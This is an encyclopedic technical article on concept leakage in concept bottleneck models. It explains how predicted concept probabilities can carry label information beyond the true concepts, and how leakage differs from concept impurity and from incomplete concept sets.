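# Concept leakage in concept bottleneck models

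## What is a concept bottleneck model, and what is leakage?

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that makes predictions in two steps. It first predicts a set of concepts, which are properties that people have named beforehand, such as "has a red wing" or "shows a bone spur". It then predicts the final answer, called the label, from those predicted concepts alone. Researchers build such models so that a person can see which concepts lie behind a label and correct any that are wrong. Leakage occurs when the predicted concept values contain information that the true values do not, and the second step uses it, so that the label depends partly on something other than the named concepts.

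### The two parts

Research groups used the idea in 2009 to recognise faces and animals, but networks that predicted labels directly from pixels soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea with a simple method, which resizes one layer of an ordinary image network to have one unit per concept and adds a training penalty that pushes each unit to match its concept.

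One of their two test cases was the grading of knee X-rays for osteoarthritis. The concept predictor, written g, turns the X-ray x into ten values for clinical findings such as bone spurs, calcification and a narrowed joint space. The label predictor, written f, turns those ten values into a grade on a four-level scale of severity. Radiologists rely on the same findings when they grade a knee themselves, so the concepts suit the task unusually well. In symbols,

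$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}),$$

where a hat marks a predicted value, and c and y without hats are the true concepts and the true label. Nothing about the X-ray reaches f except through ĉ, which is the bottleneck. The training data must include the true concept values, but the finished model needs only the image.

A concept bottleneck model is meant to let a person inspect and correct the concepts behind its answer. For example, a radiologist who gets a grade of severe arthritis can check whether the model found the joint space too narrow, and test whether the grade would drop without that finding. If she sees that a supposed bone spur is only an artefact of the image, she can change that value, and the label predictor computes a new grade.

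Such a correction is called an intervention. The person replaces the predicted value of one concept with the correct value, leaves the other values alone and runs the label predictor again. This requires the bottleneck, because in a network that predicts the concepts and the label side by side from shared inner layers, changing a concept doesn't change the label. An intervention changes a number inside the model, not the patient, so correcting the value for swelling can make the predicted grade more accurate even if swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it.

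In most experiments, researchers stand in for the expert by replacing the model's predicted concept values with the true values from the dataset, one concept after another, and recording how the accuracy changes. When Koh and colleagues corrected just two concepts per X-ray this way, the root mean square error of the predicted grade fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

Their other test case, now the usual one in the field, was CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds). *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Online workers labelled each photograph for 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as belly colour. Koh and colleagues kept 112 of these attributes as concepts and set their values by majority vote within each species, so all birds of one species share the same concept values. They called their intervention results on these birds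 optimistic, partly because the simulated expert never gets a concept wrong.

### Hard, soft and logit concepts

The label predictor can receive a concept in several forms. For a yes-or-no concept, the concept predictor first computes an unbounded score, the logit. The sigmoid function, σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)), converts this to a probability, so logits of 2.2, 0 and −2.2 become 0.90, 0.50 and 0.10. Rounding the probability gives a 1 or 0. A model that passes on the logit has logit concepts, one that passes on the probability has soft concepts, and one that passes on the rounded value has hard concepts.

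The meanings of "hard" and "soft" vary slightly between papers. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) call a model "hard" only if it passes on binary values and its two parts were trained separately, and "soft" only if its parts were trained together.

How a person intervenes depends on the form of the concepts. With hard or soft concepts, the person enters 1 or 0. A logit has no value that means "certainly present", because the sigmoid reaches 1 only at infinity. Koh and colleagues therefore set the logit to the 95th percentile of its values on the training images if the concept was present, and to the 5th percentile if it was absent. They also grouped related concepts, so that one answer about wing colour set every wing-colour attribute.

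*Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) replaced the single number with a vector. The concept embedding model (CEM) computes two vectors per concept from the input, one for "present" and one for "absent", and passes on a mixture of the two, weighted by the predicted probability that the concept is present.

### Three ways to train the model

Training adjusts g and f to minimize a loss, a number that grows as predictions move away from the truth. For a yes-or-no concept, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Below, L_C is the concept loss, summed over all concepts, L_Y is the label loss, and i indexes the training examples. Koh and colleagues compared three training regimes.

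Independent training fits each part to the true data on its own:

$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_g \sum_i L_C(g(x_i), c_i), \qquad \hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y(f(c_i), y_i).$$

The label predictor learns from true concept values here, although in use it receives predicted ones.

Sequential training fits the concept predictor in the same way, then freezes it and fits the label predictor to its outputs:

$$\hat{c}_i = \hat{g}(x_i), \qquad \hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y(f(\hat{c}_i), y_i).$$

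This lets the label predictor adjust to how well or badly the concept predictor handles each concept.

Joint training fits both parts at once:

$$\hat{f}, \hat{g} = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \big[ L_Y(f(g(x_i)), y_i) + \lambda\, L_C(g(x_i), c_i) \big].$$

The factor λ is the concept weight. As it shrinks towards 0, the model becomes an ordinary network trained only to predict labels, while increasing it brings joint training closer to sequential training. Koh and colleagues chose the value that gave the most accurate labels while keeping the concepts accurate, which was 1 for the X-rays and 0.01 for the birds. The concept loss for the birds is a sum over 112 attributes, so their combined weight is 1.12.

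On the birds, joint training was the most accurate of the three regimes. The jointly trained model named the wrong species for 19.9% of the test photographs, against 24.3% for sequential and 24.0% for independent training. An ordinary network without concepts was wrong on 17.5%. The joint model used logits, and when Koh and colleagues switched it to probabilities, its error rose to 22.4%, though it responded better to interventions. On the X-rays the regimes differed little, and all three did at least as well as the ordinary network.

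Designers have reason to train the parts together and to pass on the most detailed form of each concept. However, the label predictor in a sequential or joint model learns from the concept predictor's outputs and can come to depend on any information they contain. In joint training, the concept predictor also changes in whatever way helps the label predictor.

### Entropy and mutual information

Much of the work on leakage borrows three quantities from information theory. The most basic is entropy, the average uncertainty about a quantity before anyone observes it. Scarlett (2025), in the university notes *CS5275 Lecture 8*, explains entropy in terms of surprise. Learning that an event of probability p has happened yields log₂(1/p) bits of information, so rarer events yield more. The entropy H(X) is the average yield over all the values that X can take. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit,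 while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only about 0.47 bits because its tosses are more predictable. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

Mutual information is the amount by which observing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X),$$

where H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin behind a screen and calls out the result, but gets it wrong one time in ten. The uncertainty is 1 bit before the call and 0.47 bits after it, so the call carries 0.53 bits about the coin. A perfectly reliable call would carry the whole bit. A call made at random would carry nothing.

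Conditional mutual information is what X adds about Y for someone who already knows a third quantity, Z:

$$I(X;Y \mid Z) = H(Y \mid Z) - H(Y \mid X, Z).$$

If someone tosses two fair coins and counts the heads, knowing the first coin's result leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the count. The second coin's result supplies that bit, so its conditional mutual information with the count, given the first result, is 1 bit. For a photograph of the first coin, the conditional mutual information is 0 bits because the photograph only repeats the first result.

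### Leakage

Let Z be the true concepts, Y the label and X the predicted concepts. If X were only a copy of Z, it would add no information about Y beyond what Z provides. Leakage is the additional information about Y that X contains and the label predictor can use.

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of an animal classifier whose concepts include "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the true values of these concepts can't distinguish them. But suppose, for illustration, that the concept predictor outputs 0.95 for fur and 0.93 for tail whenever the picture shows a cat, and 0.93 for fur and 0.95 for tail whenever it shows a dog. All four values round to 1, so the concept predictions are perfect by the usual measure of accuracy, but the label predictor can still separate the animals by checking which value is larger.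 If there are as many cats as dogs, the true values of fur and tail carry 0 bits of information about which animal it is, while the predicted values carry 1 bit.

Joint training favours this code, so nobody has to design it. Giving a true concept a probability of 0.93 instead of 0.95 raises the concept loss by about 0.02 nats. If the model could otherwise only guess between cats and dogs, telling them apart lowers the label loss by up to 0.69 nats. The code can therefore reduce the total loss even with a concept weight of 1, and a smaller weight makes the reduction larger.

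Researchers distinguish task leakage, which is surplus information about the label, from interconcept leakage, where one predicted concept reveals more about another than their true values share. For example, the value for "fur" might shift slightly depending on whether the animal has claws, by more than the real link between fur and claws would explain.

Leakage undermines both promises of the design. Someone who inspects the cat's concepts sees that fur and a tail are both almost certainly present, but finds nothing that explains why the answer is "cat". To understand the answer, she would need to know how this particular concept predictor assigns its values, which the concepts were supposed to make unnecessary. As Havasi and colleagues point out, she can never be sure whether a concept's value is high because the concept is likely to be present or because the value encodes something else.

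Leakage can also cause a correct intervention to make the prediction worse. If a user confirms that the animal has fur and a tail by setting both values to 1, both values are correct, but she has erased the difference that the model used to tell cats from dogs.

Parisini and colleagues imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade, meaning how aggressive it looks under the microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread through the body, but none of the concepts covers that. If the biopsy data contain some trace of the spread, training can encode it in the value for the grade. A doctor reviewing the recommendation then can't see that it partly depends on the spread. If she corrects the grade, she also alters the hidden signal about the spread, and the recommendation may change for a reason unrelated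 to the grade.

Two papers from 2021 first described the problem. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues found in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) that jointly trained X-ray models predicted the grade from a single concept far better than that concept's true value allowed. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues credited them with the observation in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) and found leakage even in sequential training, which fits the concept predictor without the task labels. Most later work has treated leakage as a defect to remove, but Espinosa Zarlenga argued in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) that when the named concepts leave out something the task label depends on, a model often needs some leakage to be accurate and correctable.

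## How can a concept's probability carry more than the concept?

A label predictor that receives concept probabilities can respond to differences that would disappear if the probabilities were rounded to 0 or 1. These differences contain information about the task label even if the concept predictor is trained without task labels, because a classifier's probabilities preserve part of the structure of the data. Joint training adds more of this information because it rewards the concept predictor for encoding the label in its outputs.

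### Distance from the decision boundary

The last layer of a typical concept predictor takes a list of numbers h, which the earlier layers have computed from the image, and combines them into a logit and then a probability:

$$\ell = w \cdot h + b, \qquad p = \sigma(\ell).$$

The inputs with ℓ = 0, and therefore p = 0.5, form the decision boundary. An input's distance from that boundary is |ℓ|/‖w‖, so the probability depends on both which side the input is on and how far away it is. Two images with probabilities of 0.12 and 0.27 both count as lacking the concept, but the first is farther from the boundary. If the label also varies with that distance, the label predictor can learn to use the distance. Mahinpei and colleagues gave this explanation in 2021 and considered the effect unavoidable with soft concepts.

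In *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) built a small dataset that isolates the effect. Its points form four clusters on a plane, at the heights in the table below. The concept is present in the upper two clusters and absent in the lower two, so the decision boundary is a horizontal line at height 0. The probabilities are illustrative, calculated by setting the logit equal to the height.

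| Height of cluster | Concept | Label | Probability of concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.73 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |

Each concept value occurs equally often with each label, so knowing the true concept doesn't help predict the label. The concept's probability helps a lot, because 0.88 and 0.27 indicate one label while 0.73 and 0.12 indicate the other. In the experiment, the label predictor gave each point the majority label among the three training points with the most similar concept values. It was right 85.6% of the time when it used the probabilities and 49.5% of the time when they were rounded to 0 or 1.

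The original demonstration used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Mahinpei and colleagues took a subset with equal numbers of odd and even digits but no 4s or 5s, and trained a model to tell odd from even using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts are false for every training and test image, so a model given their true values could do no better than guessing, which is right 50% of the time. They trained the model sequentially, so the parity labels had no effect on the concept predictor. The label predictor still classified 69% of the test images correctly.

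Training had pushed both probabilities towards 0 for every image, but they still differed slightly between images. These differences correlated with the first principal component of the images, the direction in pixel space along which the images vary most. The correlation was −0.72 for "is a 4" and −0.67 for "is a 5". That component alone predicts parity with 86% accuracy, so the two outputs carried information about parity even though neither concept ever occurred. The 86% is also a reason not to treat 69% as a typical amount of leakage, because parity happened to line up with the main direction of variation in this subset. A label less aligned with that direction could have leaked less.

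The result has held up in two variations. Lockhart and colleagues left out 3s and 4s instead and got 67.3% with soft concepts, against 50.5% with rounded ones. *GlanceNets* (2022), which proposes a concept-based model that rejects unfamiliar inputs, trained the concept predictor on real 4s and 5s and then tested parity on the other eight digits. An ordinary concept bottleneck model was right about 64% of the time. The paper treats leakage as a form of domain shift, meaning that the model is used on a different kind of data from its training data. On this view, better concept training can even increase leakage, because outputs that track the features of a 4 more closely also convey more about other digits that share some of those features. This account fits the paper's own version of the test, but it can't be the whole explanation, since the original experiment had no 4s or 5s in either training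 or testing.

Another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues shows how much of the data's layout concept probabilities can preserve. They generated points with two features and divided them among three mutually exclusive concepts, with 300 points per concept. The boundary between the two labels cut across the concepts, and about 60% of the points had the positive label. They trained the concept predictor first, then compared several kinds of input for the label predictor.

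| Input to the label predictor | Label accuracy |
|---|---|
| True concepts | 74.5% |
| Predicted concepts, with sigmoid outputs | 89.5% |
| Predicted concepts, with unbounded outputs | 95.9% |
| The two original features | 99.3% |

The concept predictor with unbounded outputs picked the right concept only 87.0% of the time, yet its outputs predicted the label much better than the correct concepts did. This is because the three concepts exclude one another, so their predicted values lie close to a plane and amount to two independent numbers, as many as the original data had. The concept predictor therefore passed on the original data with only slight distortion.

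The sigmoid squeezes points far from a boundary together near 0 or 1. In principle this loses no information, because each probability corresponds to exactly one logit. In practice it makes the border between the labels more contorted and harder for a network to learn, which is why accuracy fell to 89.5%. The amount of leakage therefore depends partly on how much information the label predictor can extract.

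The true values of the three concepts reach only 74.5%, but someone who saw only the drop from 99.3% to 95.9% could easily conclude that the concepts nearly determine the label. Similarly, Mahinpei and colleagues point out that a predicted probability of "increased tremors" may be a strong sign of Parkinson's disease even if tremors and the disease are not strongly correlated in the data. They also found the effect with meaningless concepts, which they had defined by random planes through pixel space.

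Other researchers had already used this property of probabilities. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) describes a small network trained to match a large network's probabilities for images of digits. In one test, the small network's training images included no 3s, so it could learn what a 3 looks like only from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits. It still recognised 877 of the 1,010 3s in the test set, and 996 after the researchers raised its general tendency to answer "3".

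### How joint training writes the label into the concepts

In the parity experiment, the concept predictor gained nothing from the information it passed on. In joint training it does gain, and the cat and dog classifier of Havasi and colleagues shows how cheaply. Suppose that an honest model gives both concepts a probability of 0.94 for every animal, while the leaking model, as before, gives cats 0.95 for fur and 0.93 for tail, and dogs the reverse. The concept loss for one picture, summed over the two concepts, is

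$$-\ln 0.94 - \ln 0.94 = 0.1238 \quad \text{(honest)}, \qquad -\ln 0.95 - \ln 0.93 = 0.1239 \quad \text{(leaking)}.$$

The code costs about 0.0001 nats, because the gain on one concept almost cancels the loss on the other. Now let the label predictor put a weight of 300 on the difference between the two values:

$$P(\text{cat}) = \sigma\big(300 \times (\hat{c}_{\text{fur}} - \hat{c}_{\text{tail}})\big).$$

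For a cat, the difference is 0.02, which gives the cat label a probability of σ(6), or about 99.8%. A dog gets the dog label with the same probability. The leaking model's label loss is therefore about 0.002 nats, compared with 0.693 for the model without leakage, which does no better than chance. With a concept weight of 1, the reduction in label loss is roughly 6,000 times the increase in concept loss.

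Leakage can start with a weight much smaller than 300. Let δ be the amount by which the model raises one concept's probability and lowers the other's (0.01 in the example above), and let w be the label predictor's weight on the difference. For small shifts, the concept loss rises by about δ²/0.94², while the label loss falls by about wδ. When δ is small, δ² is much smaller still, so even a slight accidental weight means that some tiny shift lowers the total loss. Once the shift exists, increasing the weight lowers the label loss further, and the larger weight then makes a larger shift worthwhile.

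A larger concept weight λ increases the penalty for any given gap, but the model can compensate. If it halves the gap and doubles w, the label predictor is as certain as before and the gap adds only a quarter as much to the concept loss. In practice, the code is limited because the gap has to stand out from the ordinary variation between pictures, and because training often penalises very large weights.

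Parisini and colleagues showed this process in a synthetic problem with two concepts, where the label is 1 if at least one concept is present. When they trained a soft model jointly with a concept weight of 1, its values for the first concept formed extra clusters that depended on the second concept and on the label. Rounding the values hid these clusters, and the model's concept accuracy was essentially the same as that of a model with hard concepts. With a concept weight of 0.01, the values for the first concept were distributed more like the label than like the concept.

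Joint training can also change which concepts a model predicts are present, not just adjust small differences in their scores. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, trained a concept predictor whose scores each depended on a single small patch of the bird photograph. They then froze it and fitted a linear classifier to identify the species from the scores. After training on the concepts alone, the classifier identified the right species in 43% of the photographs. After joint training it reached 55%, but concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%. Rounded scores identified the species just as well, so the extra information can't have been mainly in the decimals.

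### Honest uncertainty

In the parity and cat and dog examples, the probabilities are slightly wrong. "Is a 4" should be exactly 0 for every digit in a set without 4s, and "fur" should be 1 for every cat. It might seem that accurate probabilities would put an end to leakage. The usual standard for this is calibration, which the survey *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) defines as follows. A predictor p is perfectly calibrated if, for every value v that it outputs,

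$$\mathbb{E}[\,c \mid p(x) = v\,] = v.$$

In other words, of the photographs to which the model gives a 0.7 probability of a red breast, 70% show a bird with a red breast.

Even a perfectly calibrated probability can reveal the label. Suppose that half the birds in each of two species have a red breast. The first species is always photographed in the open, and the second always in thick reeds that hide its breast. The best possible concept predictor gives birds in the open a probability of 1 or 0, and birds in the reeds 0.5. Breast colour carries no information about the species, but the probability always identifies it, because only the second species gets 0.5. This leak doesn't require training to encode the label in the probability, since the model's uncertainty is justified and correlates with the label.

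Lockhart and colleagues tested whether uncertainty of this kind can be separated from the distance effect. Besides the four separate clusters, they made datasets in which clusters with and without the concept overlapped for one of the two labels. A point in the overlap has an uncertain concept, which is a clue to its label. They then used Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the concept predictor many times with randomly selected units switched off. They rounded each run's result to 0 or 1 and averaged the rounded results. A point near the boundary gets a mixture of 0s and 1s, while a point well away from it gets the same value in almost every run, however far away it is. The average therefore keeps much of the uncertainty and discards most of the distance. The table gives the label accuracy for each form of concept.

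| Dataset | Rounded once | Average of rounded runs | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate clusters | 49.5% | 49.7% | 85.6% |
| Two clusters overlap slightly | 48.6% | 59.5% | 99.5% |
| Two clusters coincide | 51.9% | 95.2% | 99.7% |
| Parity, with two digits left out | 50.5% | 50.2% | 67.3% |

When two clusters coincide, uncertainty about the concept is enough to predict the label almost perfectly, and rounding once discards that information. In the parity task, the averaged values do no better than chance, which suggests that the leak there came from distance rather than uncertainty about whether a digit was a 4. The row with slight overlap shows that the same soft value can carry both distance and uncertainty. Dropout only approximates uncertainty, so the split between the two is also approximate.

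Calibration alone can't make this distinction. Suppose both imaginary species live in the open, with every breast in plain view, and the model still outputs 0.5 for every bird of the second species. Half of those birds have a red breast, so the model is as well calibrated as before, but 0.5 is now a code for the species. Detecting this would require comparing the output with the best estimate that each photograph allows, which nobody knows for real photographs.

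Definitions of leakage don't separate the two cases either. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) define leakage in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* as the conditional mutual information I(y; ĉ | c). This is 1 bit for the two bird species, whether reeds hide the breast or the model has adopted a code. They validated the measure on synthetic data in which the label depends on the true concepts and a separate leak term, which they also added to the predicted concepts. Genuine uncertainty had no separate effect on the label in those data, so the tests couldn't show how the measure treats it.

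A model's probability may also reflect the degree to which a concept is present, and this extra information seems even less like a defect. Annotators have to label a beak as curved or not, but beaks curve to different degrees. Saralajew and colleagues therefore allow that some of the accuracy beyond what the yes-or-no annotations support may reflect "legitimate visual evidence". A strongly curved beak helps to identify a species, and a person can see the curve. Under a definition that compares predictions with binary annotations, this still counts as leakage.

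Whether such information is a problem depends largely on what the label predictor does with it. One way to respect uncertainty without treating it as a clue is to work out the answer for each possible concept value and average the answers. Havasi and colleagues describe this procedure for models with hard concepts. For a single concept with probability p, it gives

$$P(y \mid x) = p \, P(y \mid c = 1) + (1 - p)\, P(y \mid c = 0).$$

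For the birds in the reeds, both terms give the two species equal probability, so the average does too. The procedure also limits the effect of the cat and dog code. The answer can change by no more than the probabilities do, so two gaps of 0.02 can move it by at most 4 percentage points, whereas a weight of 300 turned them into near certainty.

The averaging model is less accurate, because it has to guess the species of a bird that a less restricted model would get right. A user may still prefer the averaging model. If the less restricted model takes 0.5 as a sign of the second species, someone who inspects the concepts can see that the breast colour is uncertain, but not that this uncertainty decided the answer. Confirming the colour would then remove the clue, just as a correct intervention erases the cat and dog code. Genuine uncertainty can thus do the same damage as a deliberate code.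 Hiding it would also be a loss, because a radiologist, for example, would want to know that a finding is doubtful, even if the label predictor shouldn't draw conclusions from the doubt.

One of Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions for treating extra information about the label as benign is that it be separate from the component that an intervention changes. A soft concept can't meet that condition by itself, because one number has to hold both the concept and whatever has leaked into it. Separation may not be enough, since Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that corrections can still do harm when a model meets Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions almost exactly.

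## How does leakage differ from impurity and from missing concepts?

A concept set is incomplete if its true values predict the label less well than the input does. A predicted concept is impure if it carries more information about other concepts than its true value does. Both problems often occur alongside leakage, and researchers do not always distinguish the terms. But incompleteness is a property of the data and impurity is a property of a single predicted concept, while leakage is a difference between the predicted concepts and the true ones.

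### Missing concepts

From here on, X stands for the input, C for the true concepts, Ĉ for the predicted concepts and Y for the label. Espinosa Zarlenga calls a concept set incomplete if

$$I(Y;X \mid C) > 0.$$

The effect of missing concepts is the information about the label that the input still holds once you know every true concept. For cats and dogs with the concepts "fur" and "tail", it is 1 bit. This amount doesn't depend on the model, so it is the same whether or not the model leaks. It changes only if you change the data or the list of concepts, for instance by adding "scales" to a list used to tell reptiles from other animals.

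Makonnen and colleagues note that concept bottleneck models implicitly assume this quantity is zero, and that real problems often violate the assumption. Labelling many concepts is expensive, and the ones a task will need are hard to foresee.

In *Position* (2026), the slides for the same paper, Espinosa Zarlenga compares I(X;Y) with I(C;Y) instead, and treats the concepts as complete if they carry at least as much information about the label as the input does. The two versions agree when the input determines the concepts, but can differ when it doesn't. Suppose that a diagnosis has four possible values, determined by two independent yes-or-no facts: whether the X-ray shows a shadow, and whether the patient has a symptom that appears only in their notes. If the symptom is the only concept, the X-ray and the concept each carry 1 bit about the diagnosis, so the slides' version counts the concept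 set as complete, even though someone who knows the symptom would still learn 1 bit from the X-ray.

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) uses "task leakage" to mean I(Y;X|C) > 0, where the input X contains information about the label Y that the concepts C don't provide. This blurs the useful distinction between leakage and missing concepts, because a model that passed on only the true concepts would count as leaking whenever its concept list was incomplete.

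The gap does give joint training a reason to leak. A label predictor that receives the true concepts cannot bring its average loss below H(Y|C). If the input settles the concepts, the lowest loss that any model can reach is H(Y|X,C), so leakage can save at most the difference, I(Y;X|C). For the cats and dogs, that is the 0.69 nats by which the code lowered the label loss. A complete concept set leaves nothing to save, at least for a model that predicts the concepts perfectly and has a label predictor flexible enough to use them. The model computes its predicted concepts from the input, so they can never hold more of the missing information than the input does:

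$$I(Y;\hat{C} \mid C) \le I(Y;X \mid C).$$

Mahinpei and colleagues built a small problem in which the missing information was easy to calculate. They drew three numbers independently from a normal distribution centred on zero. They then defined three concepts, C₁, C₂ and C₃, each of which was true if the corresponding number was positive. The label was 1 if at least two of the concepts were true. The input consisted of seven functions of the numbers, such as the sum of their squares.

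Suppose that the concept list contains only C₁ and C₂. They settle the label when they agree, but half the time they differ, and the label then depends entirely on C₃, which has to be guessed. The incompleteness is therefore half a bit, and the best possible accuracy from the two true concepts is 75%. An ordinary network trained on their true values reached exactly that accuracy, and its AUC of 0.875 also matched the theoretical limit. The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

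When Mahinpei and colleagues jointly trained a concept bottleneck model on the same two concepts, it reached an AUC of 0.999. Its accuracy stayed above 90% at every concept weight they tried up to 0.1, but dropped well below that of an ordinary network at large weights.

The missing half bit comes entirely from the examples where C₁ and C₂ differ. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, use this kind of unevenness to find where a model leaks. They fit a decision tree on the true binary concepts to sort the examples into groups, then check in which groups a soft concept can separate labels that the tree could not.

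### Impure concepts

Impurity doesn't involve the label at all. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, call a concept's representation pure if it predicts the other concepts about as well as the true concept does. In terms of mutual information, the predicted concept Ĉᵢ is impure with respect to a different concept Cⱼ if

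$$I(\hat{C}_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j), \qquad i \neq j.$$

Interconcept leakage is the amount by which the left side exceeds the right. The comparison does not involve Y, so Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues could also apply their test to networks that learn without task labels.

The cat and dog code is a case of leakage without impurity. The value for "fur" reveals the species, but species is not on the list of concepts. The only other concept, "tail", is true of every animal, so the value for "fur" cannot add any information about it.

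In the three-number problem, impurity occurs both with and without a missing concept. Mahinpei and colleagues measured how well each bottleneck node (a value that reaches the label predictor) predicted each of the three concepts. The concepts are independent, so a pure node should have an AUC near 1 for its own concept and near 0.5 for the others. The table gives the results at a concept weight of 0.1.

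| Nodes in the bottleneck | AUC for own concept | AUC for other named concepts | AUC for the missing concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| C₁, C₂ and C₃ | 1.00 | 0.63–0.67 | none missing |
| C₁ and C₂ | 0.97–0.98 | 0.64–0.66 | 0.74–0.75 |
| C₁, C₂ and a free node | 1.00 | 0.59–0.60 (named nodes) | 0.68–0.69 (named nodes) |

When all three concepts are in the bottleneck, their true values determine the label, so no information is missing. Each node still carries information about the other two concepts, possibly because of joint training. The label is 1 in 75% of the cases where C₂ is true and in 25% of the cases where it is false, so if the value for C₁ shifts slightly with the label, it also carries information about C₂. When C₃ is left out, the nodes reveal it more clearly than they reveal each other, as one would expect if the incentive to leak comes from the missing concept.

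This affects what a user can learn from the label predictor. The true rule gives the three concepts equal importance, but the learned rule makes C₁ look more important than it is.

Mahinpei and colleagues added a node with no assigned concept so that the model could represent the missing information, C₃, separately, but the node did not learn C₃ reliably. Its AUC for C₃ averaged 0.4, plus or minus 0.4. This wide spread suggests that the node's output rose with C₃ in some runs and fell with it in others, since an AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1. A user could not know in advance which would happen. In some runs the extra node also contained information about C₁ and C₂, and the named nodes still contained information about C₃.

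Concept accuracy is a poor way to detect these problems, because each named node predicted its own concept almost perfectly. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues similarly found that two models of three independent concepts had the same concept and label accuracy but very different correlations among their predicted values.

Comparing concepts in pairs can also miss information that several values hold jointly. For example, the last decimals of two values might each look random, but whether they match might reveal a third concept. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore also test how well a concept can be predicted from the whole group of values that barely correlate with it.

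### Correlated concepts

In the three-number problem, any AUC above 0.5 for another concept is a fault, but real concepts are seldom independent. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, found that the strongest correlations in CUB were between the same colour on neighbouring parts of a bird, such as a blue forehead and a blue crown, or yellow underparts and a yellow belly. In a collection of German traffic signs, the octagonal shape and the word "stop" both appear on just one sign, the stop sign.

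When two concepts are strongly correlated, even a perfect prediction of one reveals a good deal about the other. Suppose that half the birds in a collection have a blue forehead, half have a blue crown, and the two features agree in 90% of birds. The true forehead value then carries 0.53 bits of information about the crown. If the predicted forehead value also carries 0.53 bits, there is no interconcept leakage. If the prediction always reveals the crown, it carries 1 bit, and only the extra 0.47 bits are interconcept leakage.

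Without this subtraction, a model would look impure merely because blue foreheads and blue crowns often occur together. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues make this objection to older measures from disentanglement research, which tries to separate the independent factors behind a set of images and treats any dependence between the learned values as a defect. Because the features of real birds are correlated, a model could meet that standard only by getting some of the birds wrong.

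Correlation can also cause impurity, because a model may learn to predict one concept from another. Heidemann and colleagues trained concept predictors without a label predictor. When they edited the bill out of a bird photograph, the model still predicted with high confidence that the bill was black, shorter than the head and "all-purpose" in shape. Two of these predictions remained after they removed the whole head. The model must have inferred the bill from something else in the picture. If it used the plumage, for example, its bill predictions would reveal more about the plumage than the real bill does. Across CUB, the predictions for strongly correlated pairs were also less accurate on birds that had only one of the two concepts.

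To control the correlation, Heidemann and colleagues generated 10,000 images containing two to four simple solids. They varied how often a torus appeared together with an icosphere, a ball built from flat triangles, and then tested the models on images in which the shapes occurred independently. Accuracy stayed high for the torus but fell for the icosphere once the correlation in training reached about 0.9, or at lower correlations when there were fewer training images. When the two shapes always appeared together in training, test accuracy was 99.5% for the torus and 43.1% for the icosphere. The model had apparently learned to recognise the torus and used it to predict both shapes.

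Subtracting the true correlation cannot reveal this fault on the training data. If the torus and the icosphere always occur together, their true values share all their information, and no predicted value can share more. The interconcept leakage is therefore zero even if the model cannot recognize an icosphere. The fault becomes measurable only when the shapes occur apart, so a model that passes a purity test may still fail the same test on data with different correlations.

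### Two definitions of task leakage

Researchers have defined task leakage in two ways. One is the conditional measure of Makonnen and colleagues, which Ragkousis and Parbhoo had already proposed:

$$I(Y;\hat{C} \mid C).$$

Espinosa Zarlenga instead compares each predicted concept with its own true value:

$$I(\hat{C}_i;Y) - I(C_i;Y).$$

For the cat and dog code, both definitions give 1 bit. In other cases, one gives 1 bit and the other gives 0 bits.

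Suppose two independent concepts are each true half the time, and the label is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of them is true. Suppose also that the first predicted concept encodes both concepts, as in this table.

| C₁ | C₂ | Label | Predicted value for C₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |

The true value of C₁ carries no information about the label, because the label is 1 half the time whether C₁ is true or false. The predicted value determines the label, so the per-concept difference is 1 bit. The conditional measure is 0, because the true values of both concepts already determine the label.

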